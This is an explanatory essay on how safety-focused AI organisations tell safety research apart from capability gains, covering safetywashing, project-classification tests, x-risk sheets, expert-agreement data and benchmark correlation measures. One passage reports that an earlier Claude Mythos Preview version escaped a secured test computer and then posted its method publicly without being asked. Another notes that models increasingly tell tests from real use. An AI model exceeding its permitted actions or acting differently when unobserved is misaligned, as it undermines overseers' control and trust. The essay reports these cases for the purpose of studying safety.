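# Separating safety research from capability advancement in safety-focused organisations

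## What has to be separated, and why it is hard

AI safety research aims to reduce the harm that AI systems may cause through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. Nonprofits do some of this work, as do safety teams at the companies that build the most capable systems. Much of it also makes AI better at tasks in general. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, removes some hazards and makes the model more useful for almost everything. So an organisation can spend years on what it calls safety and mostly speed up the technology whose dangers it set out to reduce. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and whether anyone inside or outside the organisation can reliably tell.

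### Four terms

*What Is AI Safety?*, by the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), gives the simplest definition of **safety research**, which is any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from making or using AI systems. The forum post *When is AI safety research harmful?* gives the example of a very capable cleaning robot whose designer must express its goal as a number. The robot might encounter a baby, a priceless vase or a frayed electric wire. Working out how to make it clean the floor without causing a disaster is safety research.

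The definition is contested. Harding and Kirk-Giannini found no consensus in practice on what belongs to the field, and they argue against the common habit of reserving the word for catastrophic risks from future systems, which leaves out bias and privacy. They add that the boundary affects who counts as an expert and what gets funded. For an organisation trying to police itself, the definition is awkward because it rests on aims, while the other three terms are about effects. A project with a sincere safety aim can have all sorts of effects.

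A model's **general capabilities** are how well it does on typical tasks of knowledge, reasoning and action. A **capabilities externality**, a term from *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), is a gain in general capabilities that comes as a side effect of work on a safety goal. Similarly, a haulage firm that fits better brakes to prevent crashes may find that its lorries can also keep to a faster timetable.

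**Differential safety progress** is improvement in safety beyond what the accompanying gain in general capabilities would have brought. For example, if pupils read better after a year on a new reading scheme, some of the improvement would have come with age, and only the rest is due to the scheme. Similarly, if a larger model makes fewer factual errors only because it is larger, a safety team that reports the lower error rate has not shown differential progress.

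### Where the idea came from

The idea behind that last term predates today's AI industry. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argued that probably nobody can prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential, but that people can influence how fast different technologies arrive and in what order. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of the others. In biotechnology, that meant promoting vaccines, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons. In nanotechnology, it meant deploying defences before many independent powers acquired the means of attack. He considered a development neutral for security if it advanced attack and defence equally.

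Bostrom thought superintelligence was dangerous, but he did not list advanced AI among the things to delay. He thought people would have to face the danger at some point anyway, and that getting superintelligence early was desirable because it could help with other risks. The later use of his idea to sort research within AI is therefore an adaptation, and it addresses a harder problem than the one he described. A vaccine and a weapon are separate products, so a funder can pay for one and refuse the other, but in AI the safety property and the dangerous ability are often in the same model and improve through the same training. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with ordinary computing, where engineers can more readily distinguish a faster machine from a more secure one.

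### How safety work can leave risk unchanged or higher

A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, so some accidents become rarer. But it can also give more help to someone with bad intentions, and do more damage if it pursues a goal its makers did not intend. Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that a gain in general capabilities can either raise or lower total risk.

They then compare two ways of improving an existing model on some safety measure. The first produces a model that scores better on safety and is otherwise as capable as before. The second produces a model with the same improved safety score that is also more capable. A researcher can report the same safety result for either model, but whether the more capable one makes the world safer depends on what people, and the model, do with the extra ability.

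A more reliable model can increase expected harm if people use it more or trust it with more sensitive tasks. Expected harm is roughly the chance of failure per task, times the number of tasks, times the harm each failure does. If a new model halves the chance of failure and its users, finding it reliable, give it three times as many tasks, expected harm rises by half. If those tasks are also twice as sensitive, it triples. These figures are invented, but Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has described the same pattern in one of its own products. In its April 2026 system card (the document that reports a model's test results), it wrote that Claude Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model to date by a wide margin, and that it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. "Aligned" here means, roughly, acting as its designers and users intend.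 The company compared the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up more dangerous climbs. Earlier versions, which were given more freedom than previous models, did some alarming things. In one test, a simulated user told the model to try to break out of a secured computer and get a message to the researcher. It did so, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Anthropic still found Mythos Preview less risky than its predecessor on every assessment that isolated the model's inclinations from its abilities. The added risk came from what it could do and how people used it.

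This is one company's account of its own model. Outside evidence supports it, at least on misuse. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. It also reports that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities may go unnoticed before release.

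*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that as AI takes over more of AI research, safety may be harder to speed up than capabilities because it is harder to measure. If so, a general acceleration widens the gap between them even when both kinds of work benefit. Safety is harder to measure because, as *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) observes, mainstream AI research shows what a system can do, while safety research has to show what nobody can make it do. Showing that a system won't fail under any condition an attacker might try is harder than displaying a success. An organisation that rewards visible results will therefore tend to reward capability work, even if nobody chose to favour it.

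Safety work can also have harmful side effects when it doesn't advance general capabilities. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some alignment techniques may help malicious users because they give people fine control over a model's behaviour. Capabilities externalities are still the side effect most relevant to an organisation worried about becoming an ordinary AI company.

### Four kinds of organisation

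What separation asks for depends on what the organisation makes.

An independent nonprofit research group usually does not train frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest general capabilities of their time. It produces ideas, so the side effects of its work spread through papers, code and conversation. For example, according to Richard Ngo's *Defining alignment research* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, kept secret its theoretical work on how agents reason because it thought the work could advance capabilities. Such a group mainly has to decide which projects to take on and what to publish.

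Outside evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, test models that other organisations have built. To learn whether a model can do something dangerous, an evaluator must get the best possible performance out of it, and the methods for doing that can interest developers who simply want better performance. Developers can start optimising for a test once it is published. Evaluators also depend on developers for access to models.

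A safety team inside an AI company has little say over where its results go. If a technique makes the product better, the company will use it. In this setting, separation depends largely on the team's budget, mandate and authority. OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to build a roughly human-level automated researcher to help align even stronger systems, and OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. According to *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024 and reportedly broke the promise.

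Finally, some frontier developers, including Anthropic, call safety their mission. They advance capabilities deliberately rather than as a side effect, arguing that safety-minded people should be at the frontier. A rule against training large models would therefore force Anthropic to close, though it would not affect MIRI. Since such companies clearly do capability work, the more useful questions for an outsider are how much they do, under what conditions, and whether their safety work would continue if it stopped helping the product.

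### Safetywashing and the ordinary pressures

The word "safetywashing" is modelled on greenwashing, the practice of making a company look kinder to the environment than it is. Adam Scholl proposed it in *Safetywashing* (2022), a short post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. His example of greenwashing was an oil company that spends little on a butterfly preserve and many millions on advertising it. His AI example was a start-up that planned to train models to operate every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". A commenter replied that people in AI ethics had used the word in 2018, so Scholl may have popularised it rather than invented it. A later forum post, *Beware safety-washing*, independently presented much the same idea.

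Scholl used "safetywashing" to mean misleading presentation, by analogy with greenwashing, though he allowed that some of the hotels that ask guests to reuse their towels sincerely care about the environment. Ren and colleagues defined it more technically, as presenting work as safety research when it improves safety no more than it improves everything else, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. They found that many common safety tests largely track general capabilities, and they named three ways safetywashing comes about.

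Ren and colleagues describe three ways capability work can come to be accepted as safety research. In the first, which they call safety by association, readers tend to accept work as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher released it, even where the same paper under other names would pass as ordinary capability work. In the second, public relations, a company under public or regulatory pressure looks responsible by reporting safety scores that rise with capability anyway. In the third, grant-seeking, researchers have reason to describe capability work in safety terms when the money is for safety. Ren and colleagues offer this as a diagnosis and do not count how often each process occurs, but it fits the kinds of organisation above fairly well. Association matters most for in-company teams and developers with a safety reputation, and grant-seeking matters most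 for nonprofits.

Much of the pressure toward capability work exists even when that work is described accurately. Customers prefer smarter assistants, so capability brings in revenue, and a company that depends on revenue will find reasons to fund whatever improves the product. Able researchers want to work with the best models, and an organisation that cannot offer them may lose staff to one that can. Computing power is expensive and limited, so safety experiments compete with product teams for it. Hendrycks and Mazeika list competition and productivity pressure among the causes of accidents in many industries, because both lead teams to cut corners and ignore warning signs. They also treat the size of a safety team and its computing budget as safety factors in their own right. In the discussion under his post, Scholl described a subtler pressure on recruits, who persuade themselves that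 capability work somehow helps with safety because the organisation's leaders often speak of safety.

### The case against the distinction

Many researchers think it is a mistake to divide the work this way. Ngo argues that "alignment" and "capabilities" are useful terms for describing AI systems but not for describing research, because good research connects fields in ways that nobody foresees. Darwin, for example, studied barnacles and finches and arrived at principles for all of life. Ngo also lists safety work that has raised capabilities or plausibly will. Training on human feedback made language models more obedient and also better at carrying out tasks coherently. Models trained to criticise other models' answers found hundreds of errors in training data that people had rated flawless, which helps to catch misbehaviour but also yields better data for the next model. Researchers also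 disagree about which effects are good, since that depends on how hard they think alignment is. Ngo thinks most machine-learning research is neither alignment nor capabilities work, because it improves narrow applications.

The definitions of alignment and capability can overlap even in a simple case. The forum post *Alignment and capabilities* points out that if alignment means doing what the programmer intends, a chess program that wins more often is both better aligned and more capable. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* treats the overlap as an opportunity and encourages capability researchers to look for projects that advance both.

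Another objection is that safety work which avoids capabilities ends up irrelevant. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who themselves oppose racing to build powerful AI, explain the reasoning behind it. Results from weak systems may not carry over to strong ones, so researchers need strong ones to study. Strong systems may also do much of the alignment research themselves. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), alignment difficulties may themselves hold capabilities back, because nobody can make good use of an uncontrollable system. If so, solving them will speed capabilities up, however careful the organisation is.

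In reply to an early version of the irrelevance argument, Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote that many neglected safety problems can be worked on without advancing capabilities, and that safety researchers can let the rest of the field build stronger models and then study those. This reply works well for researchers with access to the models, but it is weaker when the research requires a model's inner workings or training process and the developer keeps both private.

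Ngo's objections seem strongest against labels for whole fields, such as the assumption that all work on understanding a model's internals is safety work. They bear less on particular choices. An organisation doesn't need to predict scientific breakthroughs to see that training a larger model for sale differs from testing whether an existing one can be tricked into helping with a weapon. Ngo himself keeps both words, as the ends of a spectrum, and Hendrycks and Mazeika warn against treating safety and capabilities as opposed. The difference is therefore one of degree, which an organisation can estimate but may get wrong. Whether the work benefits humanity also depends on who applies the results, as *Safety isn't safety without a social model* argues of all technical fields.

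An organisation that accepts that safety and capability research differ in degree faces the practical problems in a rough order. It has to classify a project before work starts, with little evidence, and can measure afterwards whether safety improved more than capability. If the work advances both, the organisation still has to decide whether to do it and whether to publish it. Founders and funders can then write limits, make them hard for later managers to undo, and learn from how similar rules have worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. Watching for gradual drift comes last because drift has to be measured against a stated purpose.

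## Classifying a project before work starts

A project is easiest to change before anyone has trained a model or published anything, but at that stage a reviewer has only a description of the work and some knowledge of the people proposing it. Researchers have proposed five tests for sorting projects on that evidence, based on the researcher's motive, the project's aim, its likely effects, its methods, and whether it will make models generally more capable.

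### Motives and aims

A commenter on *Defining alignment research* proposed the motive test, under which work counts as alignment research when its main goal is to find out how to make AI systems aligned, and as capabilities research when its main goal is to make them more capable. Many researchers spend their days on how to design the training run that will produce human-level AI. The commenter wanted them instead to suppose that their colleagues had succeeded with today's methods, and to ask whether the result would be aligned and how to improve the odds that it would be. Motives are also fairly easy to learn, since people usually state them, and researchers know their own motives better than they know the long-run effects of their work.

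Ngo replied with some awkward cases. A team that trains a frontier model to study its alignment would pass the motive test, even though the training run directly advances capabilities. Ngo guessed that a good part of the Anthropic team that scales up its models has this motive. He also pointed to Chris Olah, who is known for studying the inner workings of neural networks. Someone could read all of Olah's papers and still not know whether he counted as an alignment researcher, because that would depend on how much he was motivated by alignment rather than curiosity.

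Ngo also thought the test would favour insiders. If funders judged by motive, they would give grants to people who had learned to say the right things, and nobody could classify a stranger's paper without finding out how close the author was to the safety community. He added that curiosity has driven many of the great discoveries. Another participant disagreed about what to do in practice and preferred to hire people who care how AI turns out, because they steer towards useful problems.

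The original commenter then conceded much of the argument, agreeing that grantmakers should judge a proposal by how useful the work looks for alignment, not by the researcher's intentions. The motive test was meant as advice for people choosing their own work. It seems sound for that purpose, but a reviewer who relies on it will mostly learn how well applicants describe themselves.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini count any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as AI safety, which shifts attention from the person's motive to the project's aim. They defend this definition by asking which concept of AI safety would be most useful to have. They think most safety researchers would accept it if asked, including many who in practice treat bias and privacy as marginal. They want every attempt to reduce harm to compete on its merits, and researchers on social and catastrophic harms to work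 together more closely.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition helps a reviewer who might otherwise reject a privacy project because it is unfashionable. It is much less useful for keeping capability work out, because almost any improvement to a model prevents some harm. A model that makes fewer mistakes, for example, also gives less bad medical advice. But they were defining a whole field, which can include projects that a particular organisation should refuse.

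### Likely effects

A reviewer could ignore aims and classify a project by its probable effects. The project would be alignment research to the extent that people can use it to make AI systems more aligned, and capabilities research to the extent that they can use it to make those systems more capable. All three of Ngo's objections to this division count against the test.

Projects are hard to classify before work starts partly because research can have unexpected effects. Early physicists who studied the motions of the stars eventually derived laws that apply to every object on earth, a result that no reviewer of their plans would have predicted.

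Reviewers also disagree about which effects are good. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and thinks alignment is extremely difficult, considers most existing research useless or harmful. Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human feedback, has defended both that method and research on language models that act as agents. Two reviewers with these views could make the same predictions about a project and still put it in opposite categories.

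A form that offers only "safety" and "capabilities" as categories will misclassify the many projects that only improve some narrow application. Ngo thinks popular comparisons between the numbers of alignment and capabilities researchers are very misleading because of the same mistake.

A reviewer can still give weight to direct, near-term effects while admitting that the distant ones are guesswork. The disagreement about values is harder to deal with. Reviewers can apply the impact test consistently only after their organisation has decided for itself how hard it thinks alignment is and written that down.

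### How the research is done

Ngo's own proposal is to look for two traits in the research itself.

The first is a focus on the worst case. Most machine-learning research aims to improve a model's average performance, while alignment researchers mainly want to prevent serious misbehaviour that may be very rare and may occur mostly when the model predicts that nobody will notice. In *Defining alignment research*, Ngo compares this with computer security. He observes that security takes different skills and usually suffers unless some team has it as its main job, though in an ideal world every software engineer would build secure systems and most software work would count as security work.

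The second is an attempt to understand a model's cognition, meaning the internal processes that produce its behaviour. Ngo draws on the history of psychology, in which behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner studied how reward and punishment shape what animals do, and held that science could not study inner mental states. Noam Chomsky objected that behaviourism could not explain how people understand sentences they have never heard before, and psychologists eventually studied behaviour and cognition together. Ngo thinks most AI researchers are still behaviourists about their models. That works for narrow tasks, but predicting what a model would do in a new situation requires understanding why it behaves as it does now.

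He first considered a broader trait, any scientific attempt to understand how AI systems learn. He rejected it because most research on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training, would mainly help people design better ones.

The two traits form a grid, with one axis running from average-case to worst-case work and the other from engineering to the study of cognition. Ngo uses "alignment research" for work near the corner that combines a worst-case focus with the study of cognition, and "capabilities research" for work near the opposite corner. Everything else lies between them. He admits that placing a project on the grid is subjective. Work on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model, includes a lot of careful science, but he classes it as engineering because the best defences are still fairly makeshift. After a commenter pressed him, he also agreed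 that a project's place should depend on whether the research is feasible.

One reply to Ngo recast his traits as robustness and precision, and gave a different reason for valuing them. Robust, precise work often helps capabilities too, so it isn't guaranteed to be harmless. But sloppier work is worse overall, because it is often good enough to advance capabilities and unlikely to be good enough to solve alignment. The reply also suggested judging projects by how soon anyone could apply the results. Someone assembling a dangerous machine should fit the dangerous parts last, and research on agents could likewise begin with the parts that do not yet let anyone build one. The writer thought this consideration mattered less than it once had, because alignment theories may have to be ready for use quite soon.

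Ngo's traits are useful mainly because a reviewer can find them in a research plan, but they are still a proxy. For example, a method for reading a model's internal processes could show engineers how to make the model faster, and the grid has no column for recording that.

### The rule against externalities

In their forum series *Pragmatic AI Safety*, Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside propose a stricter rule, under which safety researchers should choose work with minimal capabilities externalities. The rule does not cover gains in a specialised ability, such as climate modelling.

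They apply the rule to one research area at a time, asking how much progress in general capabilities would help with the problem and how much progress on the problem would help general capabilities. The answers often depend on how a researcher frames the goal. Making a model truthful, for instance, combines getting facts right, reporting a suitable level of confidence, and saying only what the model itself holds to be true. Getting facts right is plainly a general capability, so Hendrycks recommends working on the third part, which he calls honesty. He notes that this work could also improve capabilities, since a good lie detector might bring out knowledge that a model had kept hidden and so make it more useful.

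Training a model to avoid gaining more power than it needs would make it slightly less capable, because it would have fewer options. Building AI that does original moral philosophy would do little to advance general capabilities if researchers used existing models and kept to moral philosophy, but would advance them greatly if researchers built a system that was good at research in general.

A strict rule will sometimes exclude harmless projects, but it spares researchers from having to weigh the safety gain against the capability gain each time. In a later forum debate, Hendrycks agreed that the ultimate goal is a better balance between safety and capabilities, but he did not trust people to pursue it directly. The effects are uncertain, companies have large incentives to make models more powerful, competitors add pressure, and researchers are good at persuading themselves that the work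 they want to do is worthwhile. If safety research ever became impossible without advancing capabilities, Hendrycks and Woodside would see more reason to accept capability advances, but they think researchers can still avoid them in many areas.

Hendrycks's opponent in that debate thought the rule gave up too much, because ten units of safety progress with one unit of capability progress are better than one unit of safety progress with none, if each unit takes similar effort. He roughly estimated that if a tenth of all AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about externalities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%, while an extra tenth working directly on capabilities might speed it up by about 3%. Neither figure rests on data, but the estimate still counts against the strict rule, because its supporters had not produced a comparable calculation.

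The two also disagreed about what counts as an externality. Companies hesitate to release models that confidently state falsehoods or fail unpredictably, so work on honesty and reliability makes AI more valuable even if it doesn't make models smarter. Hendrycks replied that commercial value and general capability are different things, and that safer products speed up AI far less than direct capability work does. A reviewer needs to know whether the organisation wants to limit commercial value or general capability.

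Topics on an approved list may need to be reclassified later. Hendrycks gave the example of work on resistance to adversarial examples, which passed the rule easily because it tended to lower a model's ordinary accuracy. If such work ever became the best way to raise accuracy, Hendrycks argued, capability researchers would take it up in large numbers, and safety researchers should move to other topics.

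### The x-risk sheet

Hendrycks and Mazeika turned this kind of analysis into a questionnaire that researchers can attach to a paper. They call it an x-risk sheet. An x-risk, or existential risk, is one that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. The sheet has fifteen questions, some answered in writing and others by ticking boxes.

The first eight are about safety. Authors explain how the work might reduce existential risk, directly or indirectly, and describe a future situation in which it could prevent a disaster. They then tick boxes for common weaknesses, such as results that rest on strong theoretical assumptions or a method that would cost the model much of its usefulness. The next six are about capabilities. Authors explain why the work improves safety more than general capabilities, and describe a way in which it could hasten capabilities or bring existential risks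 closer. They tick a box if the work:

- advances a task that capability researchers usually work on
- helps with general goals such as reasoning, planning or efficiency
- concerns an ability that goes with general cognitive ability or education in people
- improves safety along with, or as a result of, other capabilities.

The last question is for doubts and clarifications. No single answer settles the matter.

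The filled-in examples by Hendrycks and Mazeika show how much still depends on judgement. In their sheet for anomaly detection (spotting inputs or behaviour unlike anything a model normally encounters), they mention that the work could feed into active learning (a technique for choosing the most useful training examples), but leave the box for general goals empty because the two fields have had little crossover so far. In their sheet for a paper proving that many ideal decision-makers would tend to seek power, they put "N/A" in the space for describing a way the work could do harm. Both answers may be right, but a hostile reader would have challenged them.

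Critics raised this problem soon after the sheets appeared. One compared them with the ethics forms that psychology students fill in before an experiment. Most students kept their original plans and bent their answers to fit just before the deadline. The critic argued that an author can think of some remote way in which nearly any AI paper helps to reduce existential risk. The critic had spent about two years building a platform for forecasting AI and left because the work did not seem to matter for alignment, yet a forecasting paper included an x-risk sheet explaining its importance. If the sheets spread, more researchers would feel pressure to claim safety benefits, which would increase safetywashing.

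One defender of the sheets, who worked for Hendrycks, conceded that people would exploit them but thought people already exploited conversation, reputation and vague blog posts far more. A written answer is the same for every audience, and sceptics can quote and attack it. Without a sheet, the forecasting researchers could have told funders privately that their work was relevant to safety, leaving critics no written claim to dispute. The defender also suggested requiring sheets only from people who want safety funding or already call their work safety research, so that nobody else would have a reason to invent a connection to safety.

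The defence works only if someone reads the answers intending to challenge them. The capability questions are then probably the most valuable part of the sheet, because applicants rarely volunteer information about capabilities. The question about indirect benefits is the easiest to abuse. Hendrycks and Mazeika have good reason to include it, since accidents in complex systems often have many contributing causes and no single root cause, but an author can claim that almost any paper improves "safety culture".

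### One project under all five tests

Suppose a small nonprofit wants to train a language model to check its own reasoning. The model would write out its steps, look for mistakes and correct them before answering. The nonprofit worries about models that reach harmful advice through plausible but faulty arguments. The team plans to train on mathematics and programming problems, where it can check answers automatically, and to reward the model whenever its corrected answer is right.

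| Test | Verdict | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Motive | Safety | The team sincerely wants safer models. A product team with the same plan would fail. |
| Aim of reducing harm | Safety | The project is meant to prevent harmful errors. |
| Expected impact | Unclear | Better mathematics and programming are likely. Whether the model also gives less harmful advice is uncertain. |
| Worst case and cognition | Closer to capabilities | The reward improves average performance, and the team studies only what the model writes. |
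| Minimal externalities | Fails | Reasoning is itself a general capability. |

On the x-risk sheet, an honest applicant would have to tick all four of the capability boxes.

Now suppose the team changes the plan so that the model may mark doubtful steps for a human reader but not revise its answer, and the training concentrates on rare cases where a convincing argument would lead the reader to do something dangerous. The results of the two tests based on purpose stay the same, because the purpose has not changed. On the other tests, the work is now closer to the worst case and much nearer to satisfying the rule against externalities, though a developer could still use the marked steps to train a better reasoner. If the team also compared the written steps with the model's internal processes, to see whether they reflect how it reached the answer, the project would also move towards the study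 of cognition.

The tests that cover more than a project's purpose are therefore useful for redesigning the project as well as for deciding whether to accept it. A reviewer who asks only what the team wants to achieve will not notice that a safer version was available.

### How far experts agree

These tests all depend on people judging proposals, and *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gives some evidence of how consistently experts do this. It presents 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, each labelled with the one an experienced researcher preferred, and estimates that other experts would match the label 77% of the time.

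Baig and colleagues built the set by having an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, write 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers, who had six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read the proposals for each question. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before discussion, when one researcher preferred a proposal, another agreed 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, agreement with researchers who had not taken part was still only 49% overall. It reached 68% only where the researcher reported strong confidence, which happened in fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. For the final set, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements in which the two scores differed by at least two points, so the 77% describes how well experts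 agree about clear cases. The announcement of *TASTE* gives a somewhat higher figure, 83%, for the 50 pairs where the team could check the label against one other person who had scored both proposals.

Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions to find out why people disagreed. The largest identified cause, at 23%, was different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. Another 21% of disagreements arose because researchers weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. In 17% one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. Each researcher spent only about ten minutes on a proposal, including discussion, so more time would probably remove some of the misreadings, but it would do less to resolve the different expectations.

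For all these figures, the researchers scored how good each proposal was as safety research and did not estimate whether it would also make models more capable. Agreement about capability effects could be higher or lower, but there is some reason to expect it to be no higher, because reviewers would again have to predict how well a technique will generalise.

The benchmark itself was hard to classify. Under the forum announcement of *TASTE*, a commenter objected that it was almost the same as a test of general research judgement, which Anthropic could use to make its models better at all kinds of research. The project team replied that skill at judging safety proposals might not transfer so easily, and that the method would probably be more useful to safety researchers than to capability researchers, but conceded that the case was not entirely clear-cut. Using an AI model to classify projects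 does not easily solve the problem either, since the best model that Baig and colleagues tested matched the expert labels 60% of the time.

### A short intake procedure

An organisation can build a workable procedure from the better parts of these tests.

1. Before the project gets staff or computing power, its leader writes a page naming the harm it should reduce, how the results would reduce it, and what result would show that the idea had failed. A project that names no harm goes no further as safety research.
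2. The leader answers the capability questions from the x-risk sheet. A reviewer who knows capability research separately writes down the most valuable capability use of the work, without seeing the leader's answers.
3. Two reviewers from outside the project independently classify it as safety, capability, mixed-purpose or neither, and record how confident they are. Then they discuss it and revise.
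4. The reviewers propose at least one narrower design that would keep most of the safety benefit, as in the example of marking doubtful steps without correcting them.
5. If the reviewers still disagree, or neither is confident, they treat the project as mixed-purpose. That classification triggers a separate decision about whether to go ahead.
6. They date the classification, note what the team should measure afterwards, and repeat the exercise if the design changes.

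The project's leader should supply the information, but neither the leader nor anyone whose budget or product depends on the category should choose it. In a company, that rules out the product managers who would use the result, though their engineers may be the best people to ask about capability uses. A small nonprofit with nobody independent enough can exchange reviewers with another organisation, under a confidentiality agreement if the idea is sensitive. Funders can require the same written answers with a grant application and pay a sceptic to read them.

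## Measuring whether a result improved safety more than capability

Once a project has results, its team can check the reviewers' predictions against them. Two kinds of measurement help, and they are easy to confuse. The first tests a method. The team applies its technique to a model and measures how much the model's safety and general capabilities each changed. The second tests a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers run many existing models on the benchmark and check whether more capable models also score better on safety. If they do, a higher score is poor evidence that anyone did safety work.

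### Testing a method

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that anyone claiming a safety improvement measure both how much the method changes a safety metric and whether people could use it to raise general capabilities. They suggest capability indicators such as accuracy at classifying photographs or reward in video games.

Their example is anomaly detection. They plotted image classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, against how well they detected anomalies. Among ordinary models, the more accurate ones were also better detectors, so the points followed a rising line. A method that only made a model more accurate moved it along the line, leaving it no safer than expected for its accuracy. But other methods could improve detection without raising accuracy much, which put a model above the line.

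Pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of general data, helps to explain such lines, because it makes a model more accurate and also more robust. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore want researchers to improve what they call the balance between safety and capabilities. They give no formula for it, but a simple one is to subtract the safety gain that the extra capability would have brought anyway:

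differential gain = safety gain − (default slope × capability gain)

If models by default gain 1.5 points on a safety test for each point they gain on a capability test, three hypothetical methods compare as follows.

| Method | Safety gain | Capability gain | Safety gain expected by default | Differential gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 7.5 | −1.5 |

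Method A has the best headline figure, but Method B improved safety more relative to capability. Method C raised the safety score more than B did, but less than ordinary progress would have.

The ranking depends on the slope. If models gained only half a safety point per capability point, A would have a differential gain of 7 and beat B, and the two would tie at a slope of 1. A team could flatter its result by picking comparison models that give a shallow slope, so it should choose those models before it sees its own scores. If the method involves extra training, the baseline model should get the same amount of extra training without the safety component. Otherwise the team cannot tell whether the safety component or the extra training caused the change.

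The formula also treats every point as equal, which is doubtful. A rise from 90% to 99% of tasks completed safely cuts failures by 90%, while a rise from 50% to 59% cuts them by only 18%. For reliability, Hendrycks and Mazeika use a scale of "nines", defined as −log₁₀(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. On that scale 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three, so a rise from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as a rise from 90% to 99%. Switching scales can change which method ranks higher. The forum post *AI benchmarking has a Y axis problem* criticises the related habit of plotting benchmark scores over time and doing arithmetic on them to look for speed-ups. A differential gain is probably best treated as a rough check on whether a result beats the default, and reporting it to two decimal places overstates its precision.

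A capability gain can show up in a later model rather than in the one under test. For example, a model that finds errors in training data can improve the next model trained on that data. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore ask whether anyone *could* use the method to raise capabilities. If a reviewer wrote down the method's most valuable capability use before the project started, the team can now try that use.

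### Testing a benchmark

Ren and colleagues devised the best-known test of whether a safety benchmark mostly tracks general capabilities. The test has five steps, and they call its result the **capabilities correlation**.

1. Run a set of models on several capability benchmarks and put the scores in a table, with one row per model and one column per benchmark.
2. Rescale each column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores does not dominate.
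3. Find the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most. A model's weighted total is its capabilities score. In symbols, if B is the rescaled table and PC₁ the list of weights, model *i* scores (B · PC₁)ᵢ.
4. Run the same models on the safety benchmark and reverse the scores where necessary so that higher means safer. For a test of attacks, that means counting the attacks that failed.
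5. Rank the models by capabilities score and by safety score, and compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

With *n* models and no ties, the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Here are six imaginary models and two safety benchmarks.

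| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Model 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Safety rank, benchmark X | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Safety rank, benchmark Y | 4 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

On benchmark X, only two neighbouring models swap places. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/210, or 0.94. On benchmark Y, they add up to 32, so the correlation is 1 − 192/210, or 0.09. A company could climb the ranking on X by making its model more capable in general, but that would not reliably help on Y.

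Ren and colleagues applied the procedure to 27 base models, which have had only pretraining, and separately to 26 chat models, which developers had trained further to follow instructions. They used 12 capability benchmarks covering knowledge, common sense, mathematics and reasoning. The first principal component accounted for 78.3% of the variation in scores among base models and 70.8% among chat models, so a single number summarised the models fairly well. Among base models that number also had a 96.5% correlation with the computing power used in training. (They write correlations as percentages, so 96.5% means 0.965.)

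To decide what counts as a high correlation, the researchers looked at tests that people already regard as measuring much the same thing. Scores on the mathematics parts of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. Their capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. They treated correlations below 40% as low, a cutoff set by convention rather than by a statistical test.

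### The results from 2024

The models were open ones available in mid-2024, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, so the figures are out of date. The table gives some of the results for chat models.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Capabilities correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
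| MT-Bench | Giving helpful answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that try to bypass safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

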